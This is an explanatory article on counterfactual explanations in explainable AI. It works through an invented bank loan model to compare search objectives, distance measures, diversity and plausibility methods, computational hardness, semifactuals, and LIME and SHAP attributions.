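# Counterfactual Explanations and Their Place in Explainable AI

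## What explainable AI is and which questions an explanation answers

Explainable AI is the research area that develops and tests ways to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. One result of that research is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a changed input, usually close to the real one, that would have led to a different decision. For example, a refused borrower might be told, "With an income of £43,000 you would have got the loan." In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that organisations offer such explanations to people affected by their automated decisions. They argued that a refused borrower can use one without understanding the model's internal logic.

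The wider field has grown quickly. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the Scopus database for publications that combined "machine learning" with "interpretable". The number began to rise markedly around 2018 and reached 8,097 in 2025.

### A loan decision

Institutions now use machine learning models to help decide who gets bail, a loan or a place on a job shortlist, as Popoola and Sheppard describe in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The model receives features, which are individual inputs about the case, such as income, and outputs a numerical score. The decision is the action that follows, usually after the score is compared with a threshold.

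A small invented bank will serve as the example throughout. Its model uses three features, with money in thousands of pounds:

score = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years of credit history

The bank approves a loan when the score is at least 45.

| | Income | Debt | Years of credit history | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible range | 0 to 60 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 10 | |
| The applicant | 30 | 5 | 4 | 32 |
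| The average applicant | 40 | 4 | 6 | 50 |

The applicant scores 30 − 10 + 12 = 32, which is 13 points short, and the bank refuses. The average applicant scores 40 − 8 + 18 = 50 and gets the loan.

Explaining the score does not by itself explain the decision. If the applicant's income rose from 30 to 40, the score would rise to 42 and the model would still refuse the applicant. Someone who already scores 44 needs only one more point to be approved. The cases that score exactly 45 form the decision boundary, which separates refusals from approvals. In this model the boundary is a flat plane, so an extra £2,000 of income makes up for an extra £1,000 of debt for every applicant. In a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, the boundary can bend, and the same £2,000 may matter a great deal for one applicant and hardly at all for another.

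### Why a model may be opaque

The bank's formula fits on one line, but customers would still find it opaque if the bank kept it secret. Deliberate secrecy by companies or states is one of three sources of opacity that *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes, along with observers' lack of technical knowledge and the character and scale of machine learning itself. Neural networks are opaque because of their scale. A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, according to the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* (Molnar, 2025).

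The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is probably opaque only because it is secret. It takes more than 130 inputs, but Rudin reads its documentation as showing that people could follow the calculation if the company published it. The source of the opacity matters because researchers can probe a complicated model that is open to them, while the owner of a secret model may not even let outsiders run test cases on it. An applicant then depends on the owner for any explanation.

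### Kinds of explanation

Some models need no separate explanation method because their builders restricted them to a form that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a formula with few terms. Molnar calls this interpretability by design and warns that it comes in degrees. A reader can understand a formula with very few terms as a whole, but can only inspect one with hundreds of terms piece by piece. For some models, only the individual predictions are interpretable. For example, a program that labels a photograph by finding the most similar labelled photographs can show those photographs to explain the label.

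A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is made for an existing model without changing it. It may be local (about one decision) or global (about the model's behaviour as a whole). The method may be model-agnostic, needing only to feed the model inputs and read its outputs, or model-specific, relying on the internals of one type of model. Permutation feature importance is a global, model-agnostic method. An analyst shuffles the debt figures among past applicants, runs the model again and records how much its error grows. A model-specific method might find the images that most strongly activate one unit in a neural network.

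Techniques also differ in what they return. Feature attribution methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, return a number for each feature's contribution to a score. Rule methods return if-then statements. Counterfactual methods return a changed version of the case that would get a different decision. Other methods return examples, such as typical cases from the data or the training cases that most influenced a prediction.

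These categories overlap. For a linear formula like the bank's, an analyst can multiply each feature by its weight and subtract the average of that product over all applicants. Molnar points out that the results are Shapley values, which SHAP computes and textbooks classify under post-hoc, model-agnostic methods. Other techniques can still be useful when a model is readable. The refused applicant could read the whole loan formula and would still need to do some arithmetic to find out what would have turned 32 into 45.

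### The case for simple models

Rudin argues more broadly that nobody should build an unreadable model for high-stakes decisions and explain it afterwards. Many post-hoc explanations rest on a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. Even a close imitation can mislead, because it can reach the same predictions from different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it.

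Rudin argues that avoiding these problems sacrifices little accuracy, because simple and complex models tend to predict about equally well when the features are meaningful quantities such as age or income. Rudin's example is a model of three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this result does not show that the three rules would match the best model machine learning could produce. Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning tools predicted reoffending no better than interpretable models.

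The usual reply is that simpler models are less accurate. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 tabular datasets. The lowest error on each dataset was on average 30.6% below that of tuned linear models and 14.4% below that of the explainable boosting machine, a readable model that adds up separate curves for single features and pairs of features. No method was best on every dataset, and the lowest error was on average 6.4% below even that of the top-ranked method, a neural network. Choosing the readable model therefore loses less accuracy than the 14.4% suggests. *TabArena* did not include short rule lists like Rudin's. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but fall behind where the outcome depends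 on many features in combination.

Rudin objects that such benchmarks hold the data fixed. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding faults in the data and correcting them. For a lender with a few dozen well-understood features, this seems to me a serious challenge to complex models, and whoever wants to use one should bear the burden of proof.

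Another defence of post-hoc methods, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024), accepts that they are approximate but argues that they can still give real understanding if users know their limits and test them, much as scientists learn from simplified theories. Oh restricts the argument to scientific research with models open to inspection. It does not transfer easily to loans, because a refused borrower cannot check an explanation against an experiment as a biologist can.

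Language models are a harder case for Rudin's side, because a short list of rules can't produce an essay, but developers can still design them for readability. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a model whose predictions pass through a layer of labelled concepts drawn from a library of more than 33,000. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The model is only partly readable, because part of each prediction still runs through a channel without labels.

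Some of Rudin's criticism does not apply to counterfactual explanations, because a counterfactual uses the original model's own output for a changed case rather than an imitation of the model. Anyone with access to the model can run that case again. For this reason, Molnar considers counterfactuals well suited to justifying individual predictions, and has more doubt about attributions. Rudin has other objections to counterfactuals, chiefly that the numerically smallest change may not be the easiest one for the person who has to make it.

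### Reasons in expert systems

Programs could explain their conclusions long before current methods existed. Expert systems, popular in the 1970s and 1980s, applied rules that specialists had helped to write. One of them, MYCIN, advised physicians on bacterial infections. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote that experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions. When MYCIN asked for information, a physician could type WHY to see the reason for the question, and type it again to follow the reasoning up to the program's overall goal.

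Wachter and colleagues quote one of its rules, RULE009. Under this rule, a negative gram stain (a laboratory dye test) and a round shape (coccus) are together strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that an organism is *Neisseria*. They recast the rule as a counterfactual. With a slip in their wording corrected, it states that if the stain had been positive or the shape not round, the program would not have been confident that the organism was *Neisseria*. They add that the two statements are not equivalent, because some organisms that fail these conditions might still receive the same label. The rule gives sufficient conditions for a conclusion, but finding out what happens when they fail requires running the whole program.

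MYCIN's reasons were readable because people had written them. People had also done some of the work beforehand, such as judging the colour of the stain. A trained model contains no such written reasons, so somebody has to construct its explanations. Readable rules did not satisfy every audience, either. The team that built GUIDON, a tutoring program based on MYCIN, was somewhat surprised by how little the explanation facility could do for a student.

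### "Why?", "why not?" and "what would have to change?"

The difference between the MYCIN rule and its counterfactual also arises when someone asks about a refusal. An applicant who asks "Why did the bank refuse me?" is asking for the grounds for the actual outcome. Rudin describes a lender whose model contains hundreds of separate rules for refusal. The lender needs to show an applicant only one rule that applied, for instance a recent missed payment together with a high share of delinquent accounts. That rule is a complete reason for the refusal, but clearing up those accounts may not change the decision, because a second rule may also match the applicant's record.

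The question "Why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me?" contrasts the actual outcome with one that did not happen, called the foil. A contrastive explanation answers this question and can be limited to what separates refused applicants from approved ones. Answering "What would have to change?" also requires a specific case on the other side of the decision boundary, which a counterfactual provides. A counterfactual also answers "why not?" at least partly, since the features it changes are among those that contributed to the refusal.

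Wachter and colleagues hope that counterfactuals will help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would need to change for a better result under the current model. Counterfactuals suit the last aim best. To contest the decision, an applicant whose file contains a wrong debt figure needs to know that debt counted, and a counterfactual about income alone would not reveal that. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals partly because a single one can be too narrow.

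All of these answers concern the model, not the world. For example, the model might have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been higher, but this does not show that higher incomes make people repay.

For the applicant with an income of £30,000, debts of £5,000 and four years of credit history, an attribution might be: "Compared with the average applicant, your income lowered your score by 10 points, your credit history by 6 and your debt by 2." A rule might be: "The bank refuses anyone with an income of £30,000 or less and a credit history of four years or less, whatever their debt." A counterfactual might be: "With an income of £43,000 and the same debt and credit history, you would have got the loan." All three are true of the same formula, although debt lowers the applicant's score in the attribution and makes no difference in the rule.

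## How a counterfactual explanation is computed

The invented bank's applicant is 13 points short, and simple mental arithmetic gives the counterfactual income of £43,000. When a model has hundreds of features or a curved decision boundary, a program has to search for a small change that alters the decision. Its designers must decide which changes to allow and how to measure their size, and different choices can give different explanations of the same decision.

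### Removing words from a document

Martens and Provost's *Explaining Documents' Classifications* (2011) presented one of the first methods, which dealt with text. The full version appeared in 2014 as *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*. Its case study used data from a firm that helps advertisers keep adverts off unsuitable web pages, such as pornographic ones. When a model flags a page as adult content, the people who run the system may have to tell a customer why.

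Martens and Provost define an explanation as a set of words on the page such that removing all of them changes the page's classification, but removing only some of them does not. For one page, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". Removing these six words lowered the page's score from 1.05 to just below zero, the threshold for adult content. "Welcome" and "enter" make sense in this set because the entrance pages of adult sites greet visitors and ask them to confirm their age.

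Trying every combination of words would take far too long, since a page with 100 different words contains more than 75 million sets of five. The program therefore removes each word on its own and records the new score. If no single removal is enough, it takes the most effective word and tries removing it together with each of the others, and it keeps extending whichever set has moved the score furthest towards the threshold. Once a set works, the program ignores larger sets that contain it. Martens and Provost proved that for a linear model the first explanation found this way is as short as possible. In a nonlinear model the effect of one word can depend on another, so the search may miss a shorter explanation.

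They tested the method on 25,706 pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. Allowing up to 30 words per explanation, the program explained 84% of the test cases for a linear model and 82% for a nonlinear one. The shortest explanations averaged 15 words for the linear model and 11 for the nonlinear one. Finding the first explanation took about three seconds for the linear model and nearly three minutes for the nonlinear one, mostly because the nonlinear model was slow to run. Some pages had no explanation because they contained so many words indicating adult content that removing 30 did not change the classification. The explanations also helped find faults in the data. Judging by the words, several pages counted as false alarms were adult pages that people had labelled wrongly.

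Removing a word from a web page still leaves a web page, but it is less obvious what removing a person's income would mean. Wachter and colleagues thought the method would not extend easily to continuous measurements. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) call this a mistake in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. In their generalised version, removing a piece of evidence can mean replacing it with a default value. For example, if a bank's system flags a card payment made abroad, the program can replace the location with the cardholder's home country and check whether the payment is still flagged.

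In the loan example, the defaults could be the average applicant's values. An average income would raise the score from 32 to 42, and an average credit history would raise it to 38, so neither is enough alone. Together they would raise it to 48, which is enough. The explanation would be "If your income and credit history had been average, you would have got the loan." The method therefore works beyond text, but somebody has to choose the defaults, and the applicant does not learn how much extra income would have been enough.

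### The objective of Wachter and colleagues

Wachter and colleagues search for the values themselves. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit known answers. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input. They look for the changed case x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, f(x′) is the model's output for the changed case, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term measures how far the output is from that target. The second, d, is the distance between the changed case and the real one. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much missing the target counts relative to making a large change.

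Suppose the bank's program changes only the applicant's income and counts £10,000 as one unit of distance. For a rise of r thousand pounds, it minimises λ(r − 13)² + r/10, which is smallest at r = 13 − 1/(20λ). If λ is 0.01, the best rise is £8,000, which takes the score to 40, and the applicant is still refused. If λ is 0.1, the rise is £12,500, and if λ is 1, it is £12,950. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, increasing λ until the output is close enough to the target. In this example the rise never reaches £13,000, so the bank would have to aim for a score slightly above 45 or round the rise up. Many later papers multiply the distance by λ instead, so a smaller λ brings the output closer to the target.

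The search uses gradient descent. The program calculates how the objective would respond to a tiny change in each feature, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the objective most, and repeats. Where the decision boundary bends, the search can end at a local minimum, a point from which every small step raises the objective although a better solution exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random inputs and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

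The person who receives a counterfactual explanation doesn't see inside the model, but the organisation that computes it benefits from doing so. Gradient descent needs the model's derivatives, and according to *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019), access to a model's internals makes the search much more efficient. The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend also requires the training data, so an outsider who can only submit cases and read the outputs can't calculate it. For models without usable gradients, such as collections of decision trees, researchers commonly use evolutionary methods, as Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) note in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. These methods generate many changed cases, keep the best and vary them again.

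### What counts as a small change

The simplest distance adds up the raw differences between two cases, so which change counts as smallest depends on the units. With money in thousands of pounds and credit history in years, the smallest change that gets the applicant a loan is another four and a third years of credit history. If the bank counted credit history in months, the smallest change would be to clear the whole debt and earn £3,000 more.

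The usual remedy is to divide each difference by a measure of how much the feature varies. Suppose the standard deviations among the bank's applicants are 10 for income, 2 for debt and 2 for years of credit history. Improving a feature by one standard deviation then adds 10 points for income, 4 for debt and 6 for credit history.

Manhattan distance adds up the differences in these new units. Each further step in a feature adds the same distance, so the closest counterfactual gets all 13 points from the feature that yields the most per step. Income rises by 1.3 standard deviations, to 43, and nothing else changes. Euclidean distance squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root. Because of the squaring, each further step in the same feature adds more to the sum than the last, so spreading the change across features gives a shorter distance. Income rises by about 8.6, debt falls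 by 0.7 and the credit history grows by one year.

| How the program measures change | Income | Debt | Years of credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's real values | 30 | 5 | 4 |
| Raw differences, history in years | 30 | 5 | 8.3 |
| Raw differences, history in months | 33 | 0 | 4 |
| Manhattan, divided by standard deviation | 43 | 5 | 4 |
| Euclidean, divided by standard deviation | 38.6 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

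All four counterfactuals score 45, and each is the closest by its own measure. Wachter and colleagues favour Manhattan distance because it tends to produce sparse explanations, which change few features and are easier to communicate. Manhattan distance does not guarantee sparsity, however, and one of their examples below changes two features.

They divide by the median absolute deviation instead of the standard deviation. This is the median distance of the values from their median, and it is less sensitive to extreme cases. For incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 200, the median is 30 and the median absolute deviation is 10, while the standard deviation is about 69 because of the very high income. The measure fails when more than half of the cases share a value. If most applicants have never missed a payment, the median absolute deviation of missed payments is zero, and the program would have to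 divide by zero.

Another drawback of dividing by the spread is that a feature can vary widely between people and still be hard for one person to change. According to *Latent-CF* (2020), the distance encourages changes to features that vary in the training data and discourages changes to those that hardly vary. Incomes differ widely among applicants, so a rise of £13,000 counts as modest.

### Law students and diabetes patients

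Wachter and colleagues tried these choices on a dataset of American law students. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict a student's first-year grade from race, earlier grade average and law school entrance exam (LSAT) score. They then asked what would have to be different for the network to predict an average grade, coded as 0 in the data.

The first results were useless as explanations. The dataset codes white students as 0 and black students as 1, but the program treated race as a continuous number and returned values such as −0.65. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the closer result. The unweighted distance also counted even drastic changes in grade averages as small, because grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores. Normalising the distance kept the grade averages within a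 normal range.

With Manhattan distance, divided by the median absolute deviation, the grade averages did not change at all:

| Predicted grade | Real LSAT score | LSAT score in the counterfactual | Change of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 39.0 | 34.0 | None |
| 0.54 | 48.0 | 32.4 | None |
| −0.77 | 28.0 | 33.5 | Black to white |
| −0.83 | 28.5 | 35.8 | Black to white |
| −0.57 | 18.3 | 34.9 | None |

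Two of the students already had above-average predictions, so their counterfactuals describe a worse exam result. For both black students the program also changed race, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on it. A prediction may still depend on race when the counterfactual leaves race unchanged, because the program found another way to reach the target.

Small details of the distance formula affect the result. Wachter and colleagues print a normalised Euclidean distance that divides the squared difference by the standard deviation rather than by its square. In the bank example, the counterfactual under that version would have income higher by only 3.6, debt lower by 1.4 and 2.2 more years of credit history.

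Their other experiment used medical records of women of Pima heritage. A similar network took eight inputs, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and returned a diabetes risk score between 0 and 1. The search looked for input values that would have given each woman a score of 0.5. The published version of the paper uses Manhattan distance divided by the median absolute deviation, and keeps every variable within the range seen in the training data. The counterfactual for one woman was a serum insulin level of 154.3, and for another it was 169.5. For a third, it was a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. All three counterfactuals score 0.51 because the search stops when it is close enough to the target. The calculation assumes that insulin and glucose can change independently, which matters to anyone who wants to act on the result.

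### Several counterfactuals at once

Restarting the search may produce several counterfactuals, but nothing prevents them from being nearly identical. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, made variety part of the objective. Their method, DiCE, looks for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ together and minimises

average of yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + λ₁ × average of dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × det(K)

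The first two terms serve the same purposes as in the older objective, and the third rewards diversity among the counterfactuals. K is a table with one row and one column for each counterfactual, and the entry for any pair is 1/(1 + the distance between them). Its determinant, det(K), is 0 when two counterfactuals coincide and approaches 1 as they all move apart.

For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + distance)², where DiCE computes the distance by averaging their differences over the features. With the bank's standard deviations as units, an income of £43,000 and an income of £44,000 are 0.03 apart, and the determinant is 0.06. Replacing the second with a credit history of 8.3 years increases the distance to 1.16 and the determinant to 0.78. The applicant then has two routes to choose from, but the second requires a larger change than the first. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance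 between closeness and variety.

Mothilal and colleagues also changed the loss term that penalizes missing the target. Suppose a model outputs a probability and the bank approves at 0.5. Penalizing the squared gap to the ideal output of 1 would push the counterfactual far beyond the threshold and require changes that the applicant does not need. DiCE instead uses a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the output passes the threshold by a fixed margin.

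Mothilal and colleagues left sparsity out of the objective because the number of changed features is not a convex function, which makes it awkward to optimise. Their program instead edits the counterfactuals after the search to reduce the number of changed features. For categorical features, such as type of job, the distance is 0 if the value stays the same and 1 if it changes. This treats getting a new degree as no harder than any other change of category. Mothilal and colleagues recognise that it is harder, and they let users set their own weights.

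DiCE produced substantially more diverse sets than earlier methods on four datasets about bail, income and credit. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) describes it as the de facto standard for generating such sets. More recent work keeps the determinant and adds to it. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025), for example, combines diversity, closeness, sparsity and plausibility in one objective.

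### Keeping the changed case plausible

A counterfactual is plausible if it describes a case that could really occur. A program that changes features one by one may propose a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history, even when the counterfactual is close to the original case. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) adds that models tend to be less reliable where training examples are sparse, especially near the decision boundary. An applicant who follows a counterfactual from such a region may get the loan and then be unable to repay it.

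Their algorithm, FACE, does not invent a changed case. It picks one from the training data, and it requires a chain of similar cases that leads there from the person's present position. The program works in four steps:

1. It links every two cases in the data that are close to each other, leaving out links that represent impossible changes, such as a fall in age.
2. It gives each link a length, which is the distance between the two cases multiplied by a penalty that grows where data are sparse.
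3. It selects possible destinations, namely cases that the model approves with enough confidence and that have enough similar cases around them.
4. It finds the shortest route to any of them with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths in networks.

Poyiadzi and colleagues demonstrated FACE on an artificial dataset and on handwritten digits, where it turned a 0 into an 8 through a series of intermediate zeros. It sometimes found no counterfactual when its settings were strict, and could return a bad one when they were loose. A more basic doubt is that the chain consists of different people at one moment. The existence of applicants with incomes of £30,000, £35,000 and £43,000 does not show that anyone has moved from the first income to the last. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) develops the idea with a statistical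 model of how the features occur together. It favours paths with a low total improbability, weighting each stretch by its length.

Other methods keep the original search but change its objective. One adds a term for the distance to a prototype, a typical case with the desired outcome. According to *Latent-CF*, this term pushes the search towards the closest prototype and speeds it up. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021), a paper on the points tables that many lenders use, discusses Mahalanobis distance, a version of Euclidean distance that takes correlations into account. Suppose income and credit history have a correlation of 0.5 among the bank's applicants. Changing both together then adds less to the distance than before, and the closest counterfactual adds 8.0 to income and 1.3 years to credit history, and reduces debt by 0.5.

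Experts can also specify which combinations of values are impossible. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) uses denial constraints, a type of rule from databases, to forbid such combinations. On most datasets, its counterfactuals were about as far apart from one another as DiCE's. The difference was largest on a dataset where the rules allowed few alternatives.

### Changes the person can make

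A plausible case may still be out of reach for the person. A counterfactual is actionable if it requires only changes that the person could make. DiCE lets users set a permitted range for each feature or list the features that may change. FACE leaves out links that break a rule, and an applicant can add personal rules, such as excluding advice that involves a new job.

Such limits can change the answer. If the applicant cannot earn more than £40,000, the closest counterfactual under Manhattan distance no longer changes income alone. It raises income to the limit, which adds 10 points, and extends the credit history by one year, which adds the remaining three. If the applicant can only reduce debt, no counterfactual exists, because clearing all of it brings the score to just 42.

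Gradient descent might fail in the last case without showing whether a solution exists, but an exact solver can determine whether one does. The programmer writes the model and the limits as equations and inequalities, and the solver returns either the smallest permitted change or a proof that there is none. As Poyiadzi and colleagues describe, Ustun and colleagues built such a toolkit for linear models using integer programming, a technique for optimising quantities that must be whole numbers. The toolkit can also measure how difficult it would be for people across a whole population to obtain a better decision. The same approach suits points tables, where a feature moves from one band to the next. An exact solver finds the best answer by whatever measure of distance the programmer gave it, even if that measure is wrong.

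### The relation to adversarial examples

Before Wachter and colleagues proposed this search for explanations, researchers had used nearly the same one to find adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. DeepFool, for example, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. Wachter and colleagues call adversarial examples counterfactuals by a different name, and point out that many of the optimisation techniques for finding them can be reused directly.

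Wachter and colleagues see one difference between adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations in how distance is measured. Most attacks make tiny changes to a great many pixels, whereas a useful explanation changes a few features noticeably. Another difference is plausibility, since the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. This may be why a barely visible change has such a large effect. Wachter and colleagues conclude that describing a possible world is at least as important for a counterfactual as describing a close one.

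Neither difference is absolute, since an attacker can also change few features and keep them realistic. An example is adversarial because the model's new answer is wrong. If an applicant's income were £43,000, approval might well be the right decision. But suppose a network refused at incomes of £30,100 and £30,200 and approved at £30,137. The statement "with an income of £30,137 you would have got the loan" would be a true, sparse and plausible counterfactual, but it would describe a quirk of the network. The search cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses only the model's answers, not the correct ones. A developer could use the result to find the fault, but an applicant would probably take it as advice.

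### When the search is hard

The bank could find its counterfactuals by checking every possible input, because its model's three features allow only 14,091 combinations in steps of £1,000 and one year. A model with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, which raises the question of whether a cleverer method can find counterfactuals without checking them all.

Artelt and colleagues collected the known answers. They call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

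| Model | Finding the closest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Linear model with a threshold | Efficient |
| Single decision tree | Efficient |
| Monotonic model (raising a feature never lowers the output) | Efficient |
| Nearest neighbours (decides by the most similar past cases) | NP-hard for yes-or-no features; for continuous ones, efficient with Euclidean distance and NP-hard with Manhattan |
| Neural network with ReLU units, a standard type | NP-hard |
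| Random forests and boosted trees | NP-hard |

The nearest counterfactual is easier to find for one decision tree than for a forest. A single tree divides all possible cases into a limited number of boxes, so a program can find the nearest point in each approving box and compare these points. A forest's output depends on the combination of boxes across all its trees. With 100 trees of eight boxes each, there are up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations to consider.

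Searching for a counterfactual is efficient for a linear model, but it becomes NP-complete if a neural network is used to check whether the changed case is plausible. NP-complete problems are among the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check.

Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. Artelt and colleagues studied the objective of Wachter and colleagues for models with yes-or-no inputs. They proved that for neural networks with a single hidden layer, sums of trees and nearest-neighbour models, no efficient method can guarantee a value within even an exponentially large factor of the best one, unless every NP-complete problem can be solved efficiently. The proof turns a logical puzzle into a model that outputs 0 for any input that solves the puzzle and an enormous number for every other input. With 0 as the target, any method that came within that factor of the best value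 would solve the puzzle. The theorem therefore mainly concerns the difficulty of hitting the target at all, and it does not imply that the counterfactuals found in practice are exponentially too far away.

Checking an explanation can be hard as well. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), where the model is a known logical formula with yes-or-no inputs, finding an explanation is NP-hard for most of the types the paper defines. For several of them, deciding whether a proposed explanation qualifies is co-NP-complete, which means roughly that a counterexample would be quick to check but ruling out every counterexample may take a very long time. Similarly, when a loan applicant receives a counterfactual, running the model once confirms that the changed case would have got the loan, but somebody has to repeat the whole search to confirm that no smaller change would have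 been enough.

These results concern the worst case. Models built to encode logical puzzles are not typical of lending, and much less is known about continuous features such as income. Artelt and colleagues suggest looking for reasonably good counterfactuals rather than the best one, and note that existing shortcuts often produce useful explanations. But if a shortcut stops at an income of £47,000 when £43,000 would have been enough, the explanation is true, yet an applicant who reads it as the minimum will aim £4,000 too high. A lender that uses a neural network or a forest should not describe a counterfactual as the smallest possible change unless an exact solver has confirmed it.

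### Semifactuals

The applicant with £5,000 of debt might also want to know whether paying it off would have helped. A semifactual explanation uses "even if", as in "Even if you had had no debt, the bank would still have refused you." It describes a change that would not have changed the decision, and it could spare the applicant wasted effort.

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition. One approach looks for the largest change that does not alter the outcome. Another looks for the smallest set of features that determines the outcome regardless of the others. For neural networks, Artelt and colleagues list this second problem in a class believed to be even harder than finding a counterfactual. In the bank's case, this set is income and credit history, the two features in the rule that refuses this applicant whatever the debt.

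## Feature attribution compared with counterfactual explanation

A feature attribution divides the actual case's score among the features, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes a changed case. For the refused applicant, the attribution is −10 for income, −2 for debt and −6 for credit history. LIME and SHAP calculate such numbers by running the model on many altered copies of the case and summarising the results. A counterfactual search works in much the same way but reports only one altered copy.

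### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A complicated model may behave almost like a simple formula in the neighbourhood of one case, and LIME estimates that formula in five steps:

1. Describe the case by components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or the patches of an image.
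2. Make many altered copies, each with some randomly chosen components removed.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear formula with a limited number of components to the recorded outputs, so that errors on the closest copies count most. The coefficients are the explanation.

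In the bank's case, removing a feature could mean replacing it with the average applicant's value. The bank's score is a linear formula, so the fit is perfect and the coefficients are −10, −2 and −6 regardless of the weights. With a nonlinear model, the coefficients depend on σ, because a wider neighbourhood includes regions where the model behaves differently.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully. Users can check this by measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies. The choice of components also limits what the method can explain. For example, a list of important patches cannot explain why a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

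### SHAP and Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which treats the features as players and the score as the winnings.

Let v(S) be the average score when the features in a set S keep the applicant's values and the others are unknown. Most models need a value for every feature, so in practice the program fills the gaps with values from other cases. With d features, the contribution of feature i is

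φᵢ = sum over every set S without i of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The last bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins the features in S. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features there are six orders. Feature i joins first in a third of them and last in another third. It joins second in the remaining two orders, once after each of the other features, so each of those cases has a share of one sixth.

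In the bank's formula, a feature changes the score by the same amount whenever it joins, so each contribution is simply the weight times the difference from the average:

- Income: 1 × (30 − 40) = −10
- Debt: −2 × (5 − 4) = −2
- Credit history: 3 × (4 − 6) = −6

The contributions sum to −18, which is the difference between the average applicant's 50 and this applicant's 32. Lundberg and Lee require this property, which they call local accuracy. They also require a missing feature to have a contribution of zero. Their third requirement is consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its contribution must not fall. They proved that only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

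LIME's usual weights do not guarantee this. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it gives the largest weights to the copies that keep almost all or almost none of the original features. They call this version Kernel SHAP. An exact calculation has to consider every set of features, and 20 features form about a million sets, so most programs use only a sample of them.

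### Importance for the score and for the decision

The attribution explains why the applicant scored 18 points less than the average applicant, but the applicant needs only 13 more points to get the loan. The contribution of debt, −2, is especially easy to misread. Clearing the debt would add 10 points, not 2, because the attribution compares the applicant's £5,000 of debt with the average of £4,000 and not with zero. Those 10 points would not be enough for approval but would lower the income needed from £43,000 to £33,000, which an applicant could not work out from the −2.

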